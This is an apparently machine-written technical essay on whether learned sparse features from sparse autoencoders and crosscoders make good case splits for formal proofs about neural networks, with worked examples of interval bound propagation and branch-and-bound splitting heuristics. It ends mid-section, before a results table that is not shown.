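# Whether Learned Sparse Features Make Good Case Splits for Formal Reasoning About Neural Networks

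## Networks, proofs about them, and sparse features

A formal proof about a neural network establishes how the network behaves on every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Such proofs nearly always use a case split, in which the prover divides the possible inputs or internal states into groups, bounds the network's behaviour in each group, and combines the bounds. The split must have coverage, meaning that every input in scope falls into at least one case. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have built tools that pick out recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, which they call sparse features. Jason Gross, who works on both interpretability and software verification, told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that a proof begins with case analysis and that each feature "in some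 sense corresponds to a case". Whether sparse features make good cases is unsettled, because *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) showed how to build a proof from them in principle, but the resulting guarantee was informative only for a single layer and too loose to be useful for a whole model.

### Layers, ReLU neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number. Training sets the weights and biases. A common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A ReLU neuron is in one of two phases. If its input is positive, it is active and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. The numbers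 a layer outputs are called its activations.

Without the ReLUs the whole network would collapse into a single linear function. With one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Now fix the phase of every neuron. The ReLU then amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix S, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and the network becomes

f(x) = W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

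which is linear apart from a constant. The same substitution works layer by layer in a deeper network. The list of all phases on a given input is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they fill a region with flat faces, a polyhedron. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define piecewise-linear networks in just this way: the input domain breaks up into polyhedra, and on each of them the network is linear.

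Finding the largest or smallest output on one such piece is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. The difficulty is the number of pieces, since a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about a billion for thirty neurons. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time.

Language models are mostly transformers, which have an extra piece of structure. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates these vectors block by block. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one block as

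H′ = H + Attn(H), and then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′).

Here Attn is the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network like f above that works on each token separately. Both sublayers add their output to the running vectors, called the residual stream, instead of replacing them. Attention also contains a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights summing to one, so a transformer stays non-linear even with every ReLU phase fixed. The description in terms of flat pieces therefore applies only to a ReLU MLP inside the transformer.

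### Two kinds of theorem

A worst-case theorem rules out any failure in a region of inputs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give the general form:

for all x in C, h(x) > 0,

where C is the region and h is a score computed from the network's output. In the standard example C contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε, and h is the margin by which the correct class outscores its nearest rival. If h is positive throughout C, no perturbation of that size can change the classification. A single counterexample refutes the theorem. The yearly competition for verification software poses its problems in this form, as an input condition, an output condition and a network; its organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural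 network verification an open problem.

An average-case theorem bounds performance over a distribution of inputs. In Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, it has the form

E[s(y, M(x))] ≥ b,

where M is the model, s scores its output against the correct label y, and E is the average over the distribution. If s is accuracy, b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For a loss, where lower is better, the inequality turns round. Theorems of this kind leave room for failures. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a model at that average gets some 13,000 of them wrong. A strong average-case theorem about it is true, and the worst-case theorem over all inputs is false.

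Case splits can serve both average-case and worst-case guarantees. Gross described to Filan a method that splits the inputs into cases, bounds the worst accuracy or loss within each case, and adds the results using weights from the distribution. Someone who cares about rare disasters can keep the same proof strategy but put more weight on the dangerous cases, or require that no case fail. Gross warned that the bounds may then be much worse.

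A bound is vacuous if it is true but gives no information about the model. For example, every model has an accuracy of at least 0%, and this can be proved without examining the model. Running the model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Compact proofs take less computation to check than this exhaustive run, and they are meant to give bounds that are not vacuous. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the task. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a certified error rate of at most 93.87% under small perturbations on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large image collection. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have an error rate of 99.9%, so the bound is not vacuous.

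A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement, so even a vacuous bound can be sound. It is complete if it can also prove every true statement. Many practical methods give up completeness for speed, so a property they fail to prove may still hold. Giving up soundness would defeat the purpose of verification, but it can happen by accident. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which they hid from the usual search methods, and then ran well-known verifiers on the networks. They found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

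Rounding is another source of error. A proof normally treats the network as a function on real numbers, while a computer runs it with finite precision. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that broke "verified" robustness claims because of this difference alone. The 2026 competition gave 10 points for a correct verdict and took away 150 for an incorrect one, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict for inputs very close to a decision boundary depends on the software running the network.

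### Interval bound propagation by hand

The simplest sound way to bound a network is interval bound propagation. Given a range for each input, it computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each value in the network for every input in the starting ranges. In a ReLU network, the linear part of a layer turns ranges with centres m and radii r into ranges with centres Wm + b and radii |W|r, where W is the weight matrix, b is the bias, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

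The absolute value function makes a good test because two ReLU neurons compute it exactly: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x from −1 to 1, its true maximum is 1. The table gives the ranges that interval propagation produces for the whole interval and for each half.

| Value | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −x | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
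| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

On the whole interval, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2, twice the true maximum. Each neuron can reach 1, but one does so only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Interval propagation misses this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores how the two depend on each other. Splitting on the sign of x recovers this dependence, because one neuron is inactive in each half and the sum there is at most 1. The two halves cover the whole interval, so 1 is a valid bound for all of it.

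Such looseness can determine whether a proof succeeds. Bunel and colleagues use a running example with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5, and its true minimum is −4. Interval propagation on the whole region allows each ReLU to reach 4, so it gives only y ≥ −8, which is too loose. Splitting on the sign of x₁ improves the bound to −6, which is still not enough. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ fixes the phases of both ReLUs, which raises the bound to −4 and finishes the proof. Modern verifiers automate the choice of split with branch and bound, a search that keeps splitting wherever the current bound is too loose.

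The lost links between values accumulate, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the intervals tend to widen as the number of layers grows. Choosing better weights cannot fully solve this. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. But how loose the bound is also depends greatly on the network's weights. When Gowal and colleagues included the interval bound in the training objective, the bound became tight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced the certified error rate under fairly large perturbations to 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method.

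### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Verifiers split on input coordinates and neurons. Interpretability researchers have mostly given up on single neurons as units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few properties are present at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore suggests that one might recover the directions by looking for a set whose sparse combinations reconstruct every activation vector.

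A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set. It takes an activation vector x from some point in the model, usually the residual stream, converts it into a much longer vector z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from z. The entries of z are the latents. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, and with the symbols shortened, the encoder and decoder are

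z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c,

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned biases. Each column of D is the direction for one latent, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each scaled by its latent's activation. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of all latent activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

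That penalty also pushes every activation towards zero, including those needed for the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the TopK variant, z = TopK(E(x − c)), which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance and leaves only the reconstruction term in the loss. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a batch of inputs together, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

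SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. That loss is an average over ordinary text, but a worst-case proof needs a guaranteed bound on the error. Ladner and Althoff computed such bounds for GPT-2, a small older language model. They built a continuous region containing the activations that result from swapping words for synonyms, then bounded the SAE's error over that region. At layer 1, the bound was typically below 1 in every coordinate. It grew in later layers, but so did the largest errors found by a direct search, so loose bounding does not fully explain the growth. They had to build a new region at each layer because current verifiers cannot propagate one through the full model.

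An SAE describes one layer. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, describes several layers with a single set of latents. If aₗ is the activation vector at layer l, then

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗz + cₗ for each layer l.

All the layers contribute to one vector z, and each layer has its own decoder to rebuild its activations from that same z. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers, plus a sparsity penalty in which each latent's activation counts in proportion to the summed lengths of its decoder directions:

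Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖dₗᵢ‖,

where dₗᵢ is the direction of latent i at layer l. A latent may point in different directions at different layers, and Lindsey and colleagues found that most drift substantially.

A crosscoder can describe features that span several layers with fewer latents than separate SAEs. Suppose two properties persist through five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would need thirteen latents to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. Training the crosscoder takes more computation, about twice as much for the same loss at large budgets. The single z is particularly attractive for proofs because one short list of active latents describes every layer at once, and the prover can check from layer to layer how far the real activations differ from that description. *Interactions between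 crosscoder features* relies on this property and uses BatchTopK in place of the ReLU.

A "latent" is a unit of an SAE or crosscoder, and a "feature" is the property that people take the latent to represent, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presents features, understood as linear combinations of neuron activations, as better units of analysis than neurons. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* separates a stronger and a weaker form of this hope. In the stronger form, features are the basic steps of the algorithm that the network runs. In the weaker form, a feature is a noticeable property of the input that the network represents, and changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Either kind of feature would help a prover if the network treated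 inputs with the same active features alike, because one bound could then cover all those inputs.

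## What makes one case split better than another

A prover can group inputs by their active features, by the phases of neurons, or by ranges of the input coordinates. Each grouping can lead to a valid proof of the same theorem, but they require very different amounts of computation. In the example below, one split needs 3 cases and another needs 2⁹⁶. A split is valid if its cases together cover every input the theorem applies to, and its other qualities determine how much computation the proof takes.

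### Coverage, overlaps and gaps

Let C be the set of inputs in scope and y the output that the prover wants to bound from above. A split is a list of sets C₁, …, C_K, and for each set the prover computes a number Uₖ such that y ≤ Uₖ everywhere in Cₖ. If the split has coverage, then

max of y over C ≤ max(U₁, …, U_K),

because any input in C belongs to some case and obeys that case's bound. The same argument works for values inside a network. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out a split and compute a neuron's range in both cases. The looser of the two limits holds over the whole region, and sometimes it is enough to settle that neuron's phase for good.

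Bunel and colleagues also require that the cases do not overlap. This saves work, but the inequality holds without it. In the earlier example of |x| with x between −1 and 1, the overlapping cases −1 to 0.5 and −0.5 to 1 each give an interval bound of 1.5. This bound is valid but looser than the bound of 1 from the two halves, and the prover handles every x between −0.5 and 0.5 twice.

If the cases leave a gap, the prover can certify something false. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the only cases are x ≤ −0.1 and x ≥ 0.1. In both cases |x| ≥ 0.1, so the prover certifies that bound for the whole range. The bound is false at x = 0, even though every step within the cases was correct.

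Average-case proofs need more care with overlapping cases. If the prover adds up the guaranteed number of correct answers in each case, inputs shared by two cases can be counted twice, and the total can exceed the number the model actually gets right. Each input must therefore count towards only one case. Inputs that no case covers do less harm here, since the prover can count them all as wrong answers and still have a valid lower bound.

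A split on a ReLU neuron's phase covers every case, because the neuron's input is either at least zero or at most zero. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) arranges such a proof as a tree, with a case split at each internal node and a separate proof at each leaf, so a program can check coverage. The checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) confirms at each split that the two children match the two phases of one ReLU. A list of learned features is not guaranteed to cover every case, because an input may activate none of them.

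### The cost of a split

Among valid splits, the better one has the cheaper proof. Its cost is roughly

T = Σₖ (Mₖ + Bₖ),

where the sum runs over the K cases, Mₖ is the computation needed to check membership in case k, and Bₖ is the computation needed to bound the output there. The prover must also check coverage once, which is trivial for simple splits. With K = 1 there is no split at all. At the other extreme is the exhaustive run, where every input is its own case and K is as large as it can be.

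Checking whether an input belongs to a case takes little compute if a simple test defines the case. In a proof about a continuous region, the prover adds the case's defining constraints to the problem and discards the case if no input can satisfy them. Linear constraints are convenient for this. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each input coordinate has its own range and there is one additional linear constraint, sorting the coordinates is enough to find the exact minimum of a linear function. The paper's routine for several constraints took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations.

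Each case needs a bound tight enough for the threshold in question; otherwise the prover has to split it again. Smaller cases generally have tighter bounds, but *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, notes that the gain varies greatly depending on which dimension the prover splits.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) defines the ideal split as the one that minimises total bounding time, and notes that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation to this. The approximation can be poor, though having few cases is often treated as the whole aim. In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, the more thorough method of applying constraints reduced the subproblems on the lsnc benchmark from 142 million to 5.3 million but cut the running time by only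 27%. On nn4sys, which contains networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems, but the running time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds because each subproblem took so much longer.

Bunel and colleagues found the same tradeoff between time per node and number of nodes. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their best method took 1.81 seconds per node of the search tree, against 0.30 seconds for the older verifier Reluplex. But it needed far fewer nodes and solved 98.4% of the problems within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. The two programs used different linear programming software, so the results are not entirely comparable. On larger image classifiers, a method that recomputed every neuron's range at every node solved none of the simple problems within the 100-second limit.

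Reusing a case split spreads the work over several theorems. Whether a set of cases covers a region doesn't depend on the property being proved, so the prover can keep the cases and any ranges it has already computed for hidden values. Conclusions about a particular property are harder to reuse. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of neuron phases that cannot lead to a violation. They prove that the stored combinations remain valid if the next problem has the same network, the same or a smaller set of inputs, and the same or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. This gave speedups of up to 1.9 times on three tasks that involve many related problems.

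### One hundred pairs of neurons

The following network has 150 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Let s be the mean of the first 50, and call the other 100 inputs r₁, …, r₁₀₀. For i = 1 to 100, let

zᵢ = s + 0.1rᵢ,

and let the output be

y = (1/100) Σᵢ [ReLU(zᵢ) + ReLU(−zᵢ)].

Each pair of neurons computes |zᵢ|, so y is the average of a hundred absolute values that share the component s. Since s is between −1 and 1, each zᵢ is between −1.1 and 1.1. The true maximum of y is 1.1, reached at s = 1 with every rᵢ = 1 and at s = −1 with every rᵢ = −1. The task is to prove y ≤ 1.15.

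Testing would reveal little about this maximum. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, fewer than one in a billion has |s| above 0.5, so a split that left out all those inputs would look complete on any ordinary sample.

The table compares six attempts. The first five use interval bound propagation.

| Split | Bounding method | Cases | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intervals | 1 | 2.2 |
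| Three ranges of s | Intervals | 3 | 1.1 |
| Signs of the zᵢ, carried back to s | Intervals | 150 | 1.15 |
| Halves of input ranges | Intervals | 2⁵⁵ | 1.15 |
| Signs of the zᵢ, not carried back | Intervals | 2⁹⁶ | 1.144 |
| None | Chord relaxation | 1 | 1.1 |

Without a split, interval propagation lets both neurons in a pair reach 1.1, just as it did for |x|. Every pair therefore gets a bound of 2.2, and so does the average.

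Now split on s, the direction that all the pairs share:

- If s ≥ 0.1, every zᵢ is between 0 and 1.1. Then ReLU(−zᵢ) = 0, and each pair is at most 1.1 + 0 = 1.1.
- If s ≤ −0.1, the two neurons in each pair swap roles, and the bound is again 1.1.
- If s is between −0.1 and 0.1, every zᵢ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so each pair is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

The three cases cover every possible s, so y ≤ 1.1. In each outer case, one comparison on s fixes the phases of all 200 neurons. The middle case leaves the phases open, but its values are so small that the bound holds anyway.

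A verifier that splits on neuron phases would take the signs of the zᵢ one at a time. Suppose that it uses each sign only for the pair in question. A pair with a known sign has a bound of 1.1 and every other pair keeps 2.2. After k splits the bound on the average is

[1.1k + 2.2(100 − k)] / 100 = 2.2 − 0.011k.

This is 1.155 at k = 95 and 1.144 at k = 96. Every branch must therefore fix 96 signs, which makes 2⁹⁶ leaves, or about 8 × 10²⁸. At a billion leaves per second, the proof would take about 2.5 trillion years. Most of these leaves contain no inputs. For example, if z₁ is 0.5, then s is at least 0.4 and no other zᵢ can be negative, but the prover never uses that link.

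Carrying the sign back to s changes the count completely. If z₁ ≥ 0, then s ≥ −0.1r₁ ≥ −0.1, so every other zᵢ is at least −0.2. A pair whose sign is still open now has a bound of 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. After k positive signs in a row the bound is

[1.1k + 1.3(100 − k)] / 100 = 1.3 − 0.002k,

which reaches 1.15 at k = 75. If one sign is positive and another negative, s must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound is at most 0.4, and that branch ends at once. The branch that starts with z₁ ≥ 0 therefore has 74 leaves where the first negative sign turns up, and one leaf with 75 positive signs. The branch that starts with z₁ ≤ 0 has another 75, for a total of 150.

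A split's value also depends on how the prover carries the constraint back. One fast method in *Clip-and-Verify* narrows the range of each input separately. It would gain nothing here, because with s ≥ −0.1 and the other 49 inputs at their maximum of 1, the remaining input only has to be at least −54, and it is already at least −1. The prover must keep the constraint as a statement about s, or as a linear inequality over all the inputs together, as the more thorough method does. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing verifiers usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once and apply later constraints only when they bound the final output, because updating every layer takes too much computation. Such verifiers fall between the two extremes in the table.

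Splitting on the inputs also does badly. Interval propagation gives y an interval at least 0.2 wider than the range of s. Halving the range of one of the 50 inputs narrows the range of s by 0.02, and halving it again narrows it by another 0.01. To narrow the interval for y from 2.2 to 1.15, the prover must halve all 50 inputs once and five of them a second time in every branch, which produces 2⁵⁵ leaves.

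A classical parallel in integer programming is a problem by Robert Jeroslow, which Hosseini (2026) describes in *U-Examples*, a survey of worst cases for optimisation algorithms. In it, x₁, …, xₙ are each 0 or 1, n is odd, and 2(x₁ + … + xₙ) = n. There is no solution, because the left side is even and the right side is odd. Branch and bound on single variables needs at least 2^((n+1)/2) − 1 nodes to prove this, and the actual number for n = 31 is more than a billion. Splitting on whether the sum is at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2 proves it with three nodes. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) note in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* that most commercial solvers nevertheless split on single variables. They also show that some problems, including instances of the travelling salesman problem, need exponentially large trees even if the solver may split on any integer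 combination of the variables.

### A better bound can remove the need to split

The three-case proof looks impressive only next to interval propagation. A standard alternative replaces each ReLU by straight-line bounds. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of ReLU never rises above the chord that joins its two endpoints, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1.1 and u = 1.1, this gives

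ReLU(zᵢ) ≤ 0.5zᵢ + 0.55

ReLU(−zᵢ) ≤ −0.5zᵢ + 0.55.

When the prover adds the two lines, zᵢ cancels and each pair is at most 1.1. The prover therefore gets y ≤ 1.1, the exact maximum, without splitting. The chords work because they keep both bounds as functions of the same zᵢ. The running example of Bunel and colleagues has the same structure, and Planet, an early verifier that uses chords, proves it before making any splits.

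For this reason, verifiers generally try to tighten their bounds before they branch. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that it is common to split rarely because the search tree can grow so fast. Ferrari and colleagues tightened bounds by adding constraints that tie several neurons together, which reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 on two trained image classifiers.

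The value of a split also depends on the property. For proving y ≥ 0, intervals are exact on the whole region, so splitting into three cases only triples the work. A split is more useful for proving that y never exceeds |s| by much. The true maximum of y − |s| is 0.1, but without a split the chords allow y = 1.1 at s = 0, which gives a bound of 1.1. When s is split into the three ranges, all phases are known in the outer two, and s cancels, so the difference is at most 0.1. In the middle range the chords give a bound of 0.2. The split on s therefore lowers the overall bound from 1.1 to 0.2, even with the better bounding method. Intervals alone would not be enough, because in the outer ranges they allow y = 1.1 together with |s| = 0.1, a difference of 1.

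The average of y is another such property. With independent uniform inputs, s lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 78% of the time. Chords with the three-case split then bound the average by about 0.78 × 0.2 + 0.22 × 1.1 ≈ 0.40, compared with 1.1 for chords without a split. A split can therefore improve an average-case theorem even if it contributes nothing to a worst-case theorem about the same output.

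### What the example assumes

The example was built to favour a shared direction. It assumes that the prover knows s exactly and that the rest of each zᵢ never exceeds 0.1. A direction learned from data would match s only approximately, so each case would need an allowance for the mismatch.

It also assumes that nearly all the neurons follow s. Suppose five of the hundred pairs instead depended on separate inputs of their own, with the same range from −1.1 to 1.1. The interval bound in the outer cases would be

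(95 × 1.1 + 5 × 2.2) / 100 = 1.155,

and the three-case proof would fail. One extra sign split in each outer case would repair it. If only 50 pairs followed s, the prover would have to fix 46 more signs in each outer case, which makes 2⁴⁶ leaves apiece. The saving from a shared direction thus depends heavily on how many of the relevant neurons it controls.

Bunel and colleagues tested a milder version of this situation on 81 problems with small synthetic networks. The neurons within each layer were designed to be highly correlated, so fixing the sign of one noticeably shifts the ranges of the others. Methods that split the input ranges did worst. Among the methods that split on neurons, recomputing the ranges of one layer precisely after each split worked better than doing so for every layer or for none. These results make it plausible that shared structure affects which splits help, but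 they don't show how often trained networks have a direction as clean as s, or whether a sparse autoencoder would find it.

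## How network verifiers split: input regions and neuron phases

Network verifiers choose their case splits automatically during a proof. Most splits either divide the set of inputs or fix the phase of an unstable neuron, meaning a ReLU neuron whose input can be positive at some points of the region and negative at others. Both kinds are guaranteed to cover every input in the region and require no interpretation of the network, so they are the natural baseline for splits on learned features.

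### Branch and bound, step by step

Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a bound on the output there.
2. If the bound meets the required threshold, close the subproblem. It becomes a leaf.
3. If not, run the network on a point in the region. If that point breaks the property, stop and report a counterexample.
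4. Otherwise, split the subproblem and put the parts on the list.

An empty list means that the property holds. Each split covers its parent, so the leaves together cover the original region.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. Their network has inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

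which equals max(x, y). The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Since x is never negative, the neuron ReLU(x) is always active and contributes exactly x. The other neuron is unstable, and its chord gives ReLU(y − x) ≤ (y − x + 1)/2. The output is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5, so the verifier has to split.

If the verifier splits on the phase of the unstable neuron, it can finish the proof with two leaves. When y ≥ x, the neuron is active and the network's output is x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. When y ≤ x, the neuron outputs zero and the network's output is x, which is also at most 1.

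Halving the inputs never finishes it. Take the corner box where x is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1 and y is within 2⁻ᵐ of 1. In this box y − x can still have either sign, and the chord gives an upper bound of

1 + 1/(2ᵐ + 2ⁿ).

The upper bound is 1.5 before any halving and about 1.0005 after ten halvings of each input, but it stays above 1 however many times the inputs are halved. Halving could prove a weaker threshold such as 1.01. To reach exactly 1, the verifier must cut along the diagonal y = x, which halving can't do because it produces only boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

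A phase split helps only if the bounding method uses the new constraint. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that fast linear bounds may not improve at all after a neuron split, because they treat each neuron separately. A method called β-CROWN solves this with a multiplier. Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on the output g in the case z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0,

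max of g where z ≥ 0 ≤ max of (g + βz) over the whole region,

because βz is never negative where the case applies. The right-hand side has no extra constraint, so ordinary bound propagation can handle it. Every β gives a valid bound, and the method searches for the β that gives the tightest one.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, instead cuts the input region along the surface where a chosen neuron changes phase. Deep in a network, a neuron's input z is not a linear function of the network's inputs, so DCut uses linear lower and upper bounds on z. The neuron is active where the lower bound is at least zero, inactive where the upper bound is at most zero, and undetermined in any strip between these regions. The proof must cover that strip as a third case. A split on a learned direction that only approximates the relevant quantity would need a similar third case.

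Hjort and Rezine tested DCut on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a verifier that halves input ranges, in 93.53% of the instances. In one instance, DCut needed 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of them, because it solves linear programs to place its cuts.

### Input dimensions and activation patterns

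Input splitting works best when few inputs vary. Halving each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network once makes 32 boxes, but doing the same to the 3,072 input values of a small colour image would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Tools in the 2026 verification competition differ in what they split, according to the developers' descriptions that Ladner and colleagues list. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks. CORA splits inputs and neurons at once.

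The computation needed for phase splitting depends on the neurons instead. N neurons can produce all 2ᴺ activation patterns if, for example, each has its own input that can be positive or negative. Neurons that share inputs usually produce fewer patterns. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, and each changes phase along a flat surface in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such surfaces cut the space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰, which is about a million billion. Later layers cut these pieces further. For all 300 hidden neurons, the simple upper limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

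Neurons that keep the same phase throughout the region need no split, so a verifier only has to consider splitting the unstable ones. Their number grows quickly with the size of the region. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 17 unstable neurons out of 2,068 when an eighth of the inputs could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

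Phase splitting has the advantage that it must eventually end. Once every phase is fixed, a linear program settles the leaf exactly. The worst case is still exponential, so verifiers are designed to choose splits that close branches early.

### Choosing which neuron to split

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate how much the choice matters with the network

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

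where x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. The question is whether y can be −0.5 or lower. Suppose the verifier starts with the neuron ReLU(2x₁). If it is inactive, x₁ ≤ 0. Then x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 as well, so both neurons output zero, y = 0, and the branch closes immediately. Only the active branch remains, and it contains a counterexample at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7, where y = −0.6. Starting with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) closes neither branch, because y can reach −0.5 in both.

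Verifiers cannot fully try every split, so they score the neurons. The polarity rule gives higher scores to neurons whose input range is balanced around zero. Pseudo-impact, a rule in the verifier Marabou, tracks how much progress earlier splits on each neuron brought.

BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound. For an unstable neuron with input range from l to u, the chord is furthest above the ReLU at zero, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). A range of −1 to 1 gives a gap of 0.5, while a range of −0.1 to 10 gives only about 0.1. Fixing the phase removes the gap. BaBSR works backwards from the output to find each gap's weight in the bound, then prefers neurons whose split should improve the bound a lot. Scoring a neuron takes very little extra time because, as Fukuda and colleagues explain, the bound is a sum with separate terms for each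 neuron, and the verifier has already computed them.

The estimate can still be wrong, because BaBSR does not carry out the split. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist candidates, tries a split on each and recomputes the bounds with a tighter method. FSB is the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

### Lookahead

FSB looks one split ahead. Davis and colleagues tested whether looking two splits ahead is worth the extra time. Their method tries a split on each candidate, makes a further split in both branches, and scores the results. It then restores the verifier's earlier state and applies the split that scored best. Because this is slow, they used it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects every branch below.

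In Marabou, the score counts the neurons whose phases become fixed as a result of the split. If a neurons become fixed in one branch and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing 9 neurons in one branch and 1 in the other gives a score of 9/11, or about 0.8, while fixing 5 in each gives 25/11, or about 2.3. Both splits fix ten neurons in total, but the even split scores higher because it leaves neither branch nearly as hard as the original problem. If one branch fixes no neurons, the score is zero however many the other fixes. For two levels of splits, the verifier applies the formula to the lower level first, then combines the resulting scores in the same way.

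The July 2026 Marabou experiments used ten candidates, the top five levels of the tree and a 30-minute limit per problem. The baselines were BaBSR and pseudo-impact. In the NAP problems, neuron activation patterns define the input regions. The table gives the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the average time in seconds per solved problem.

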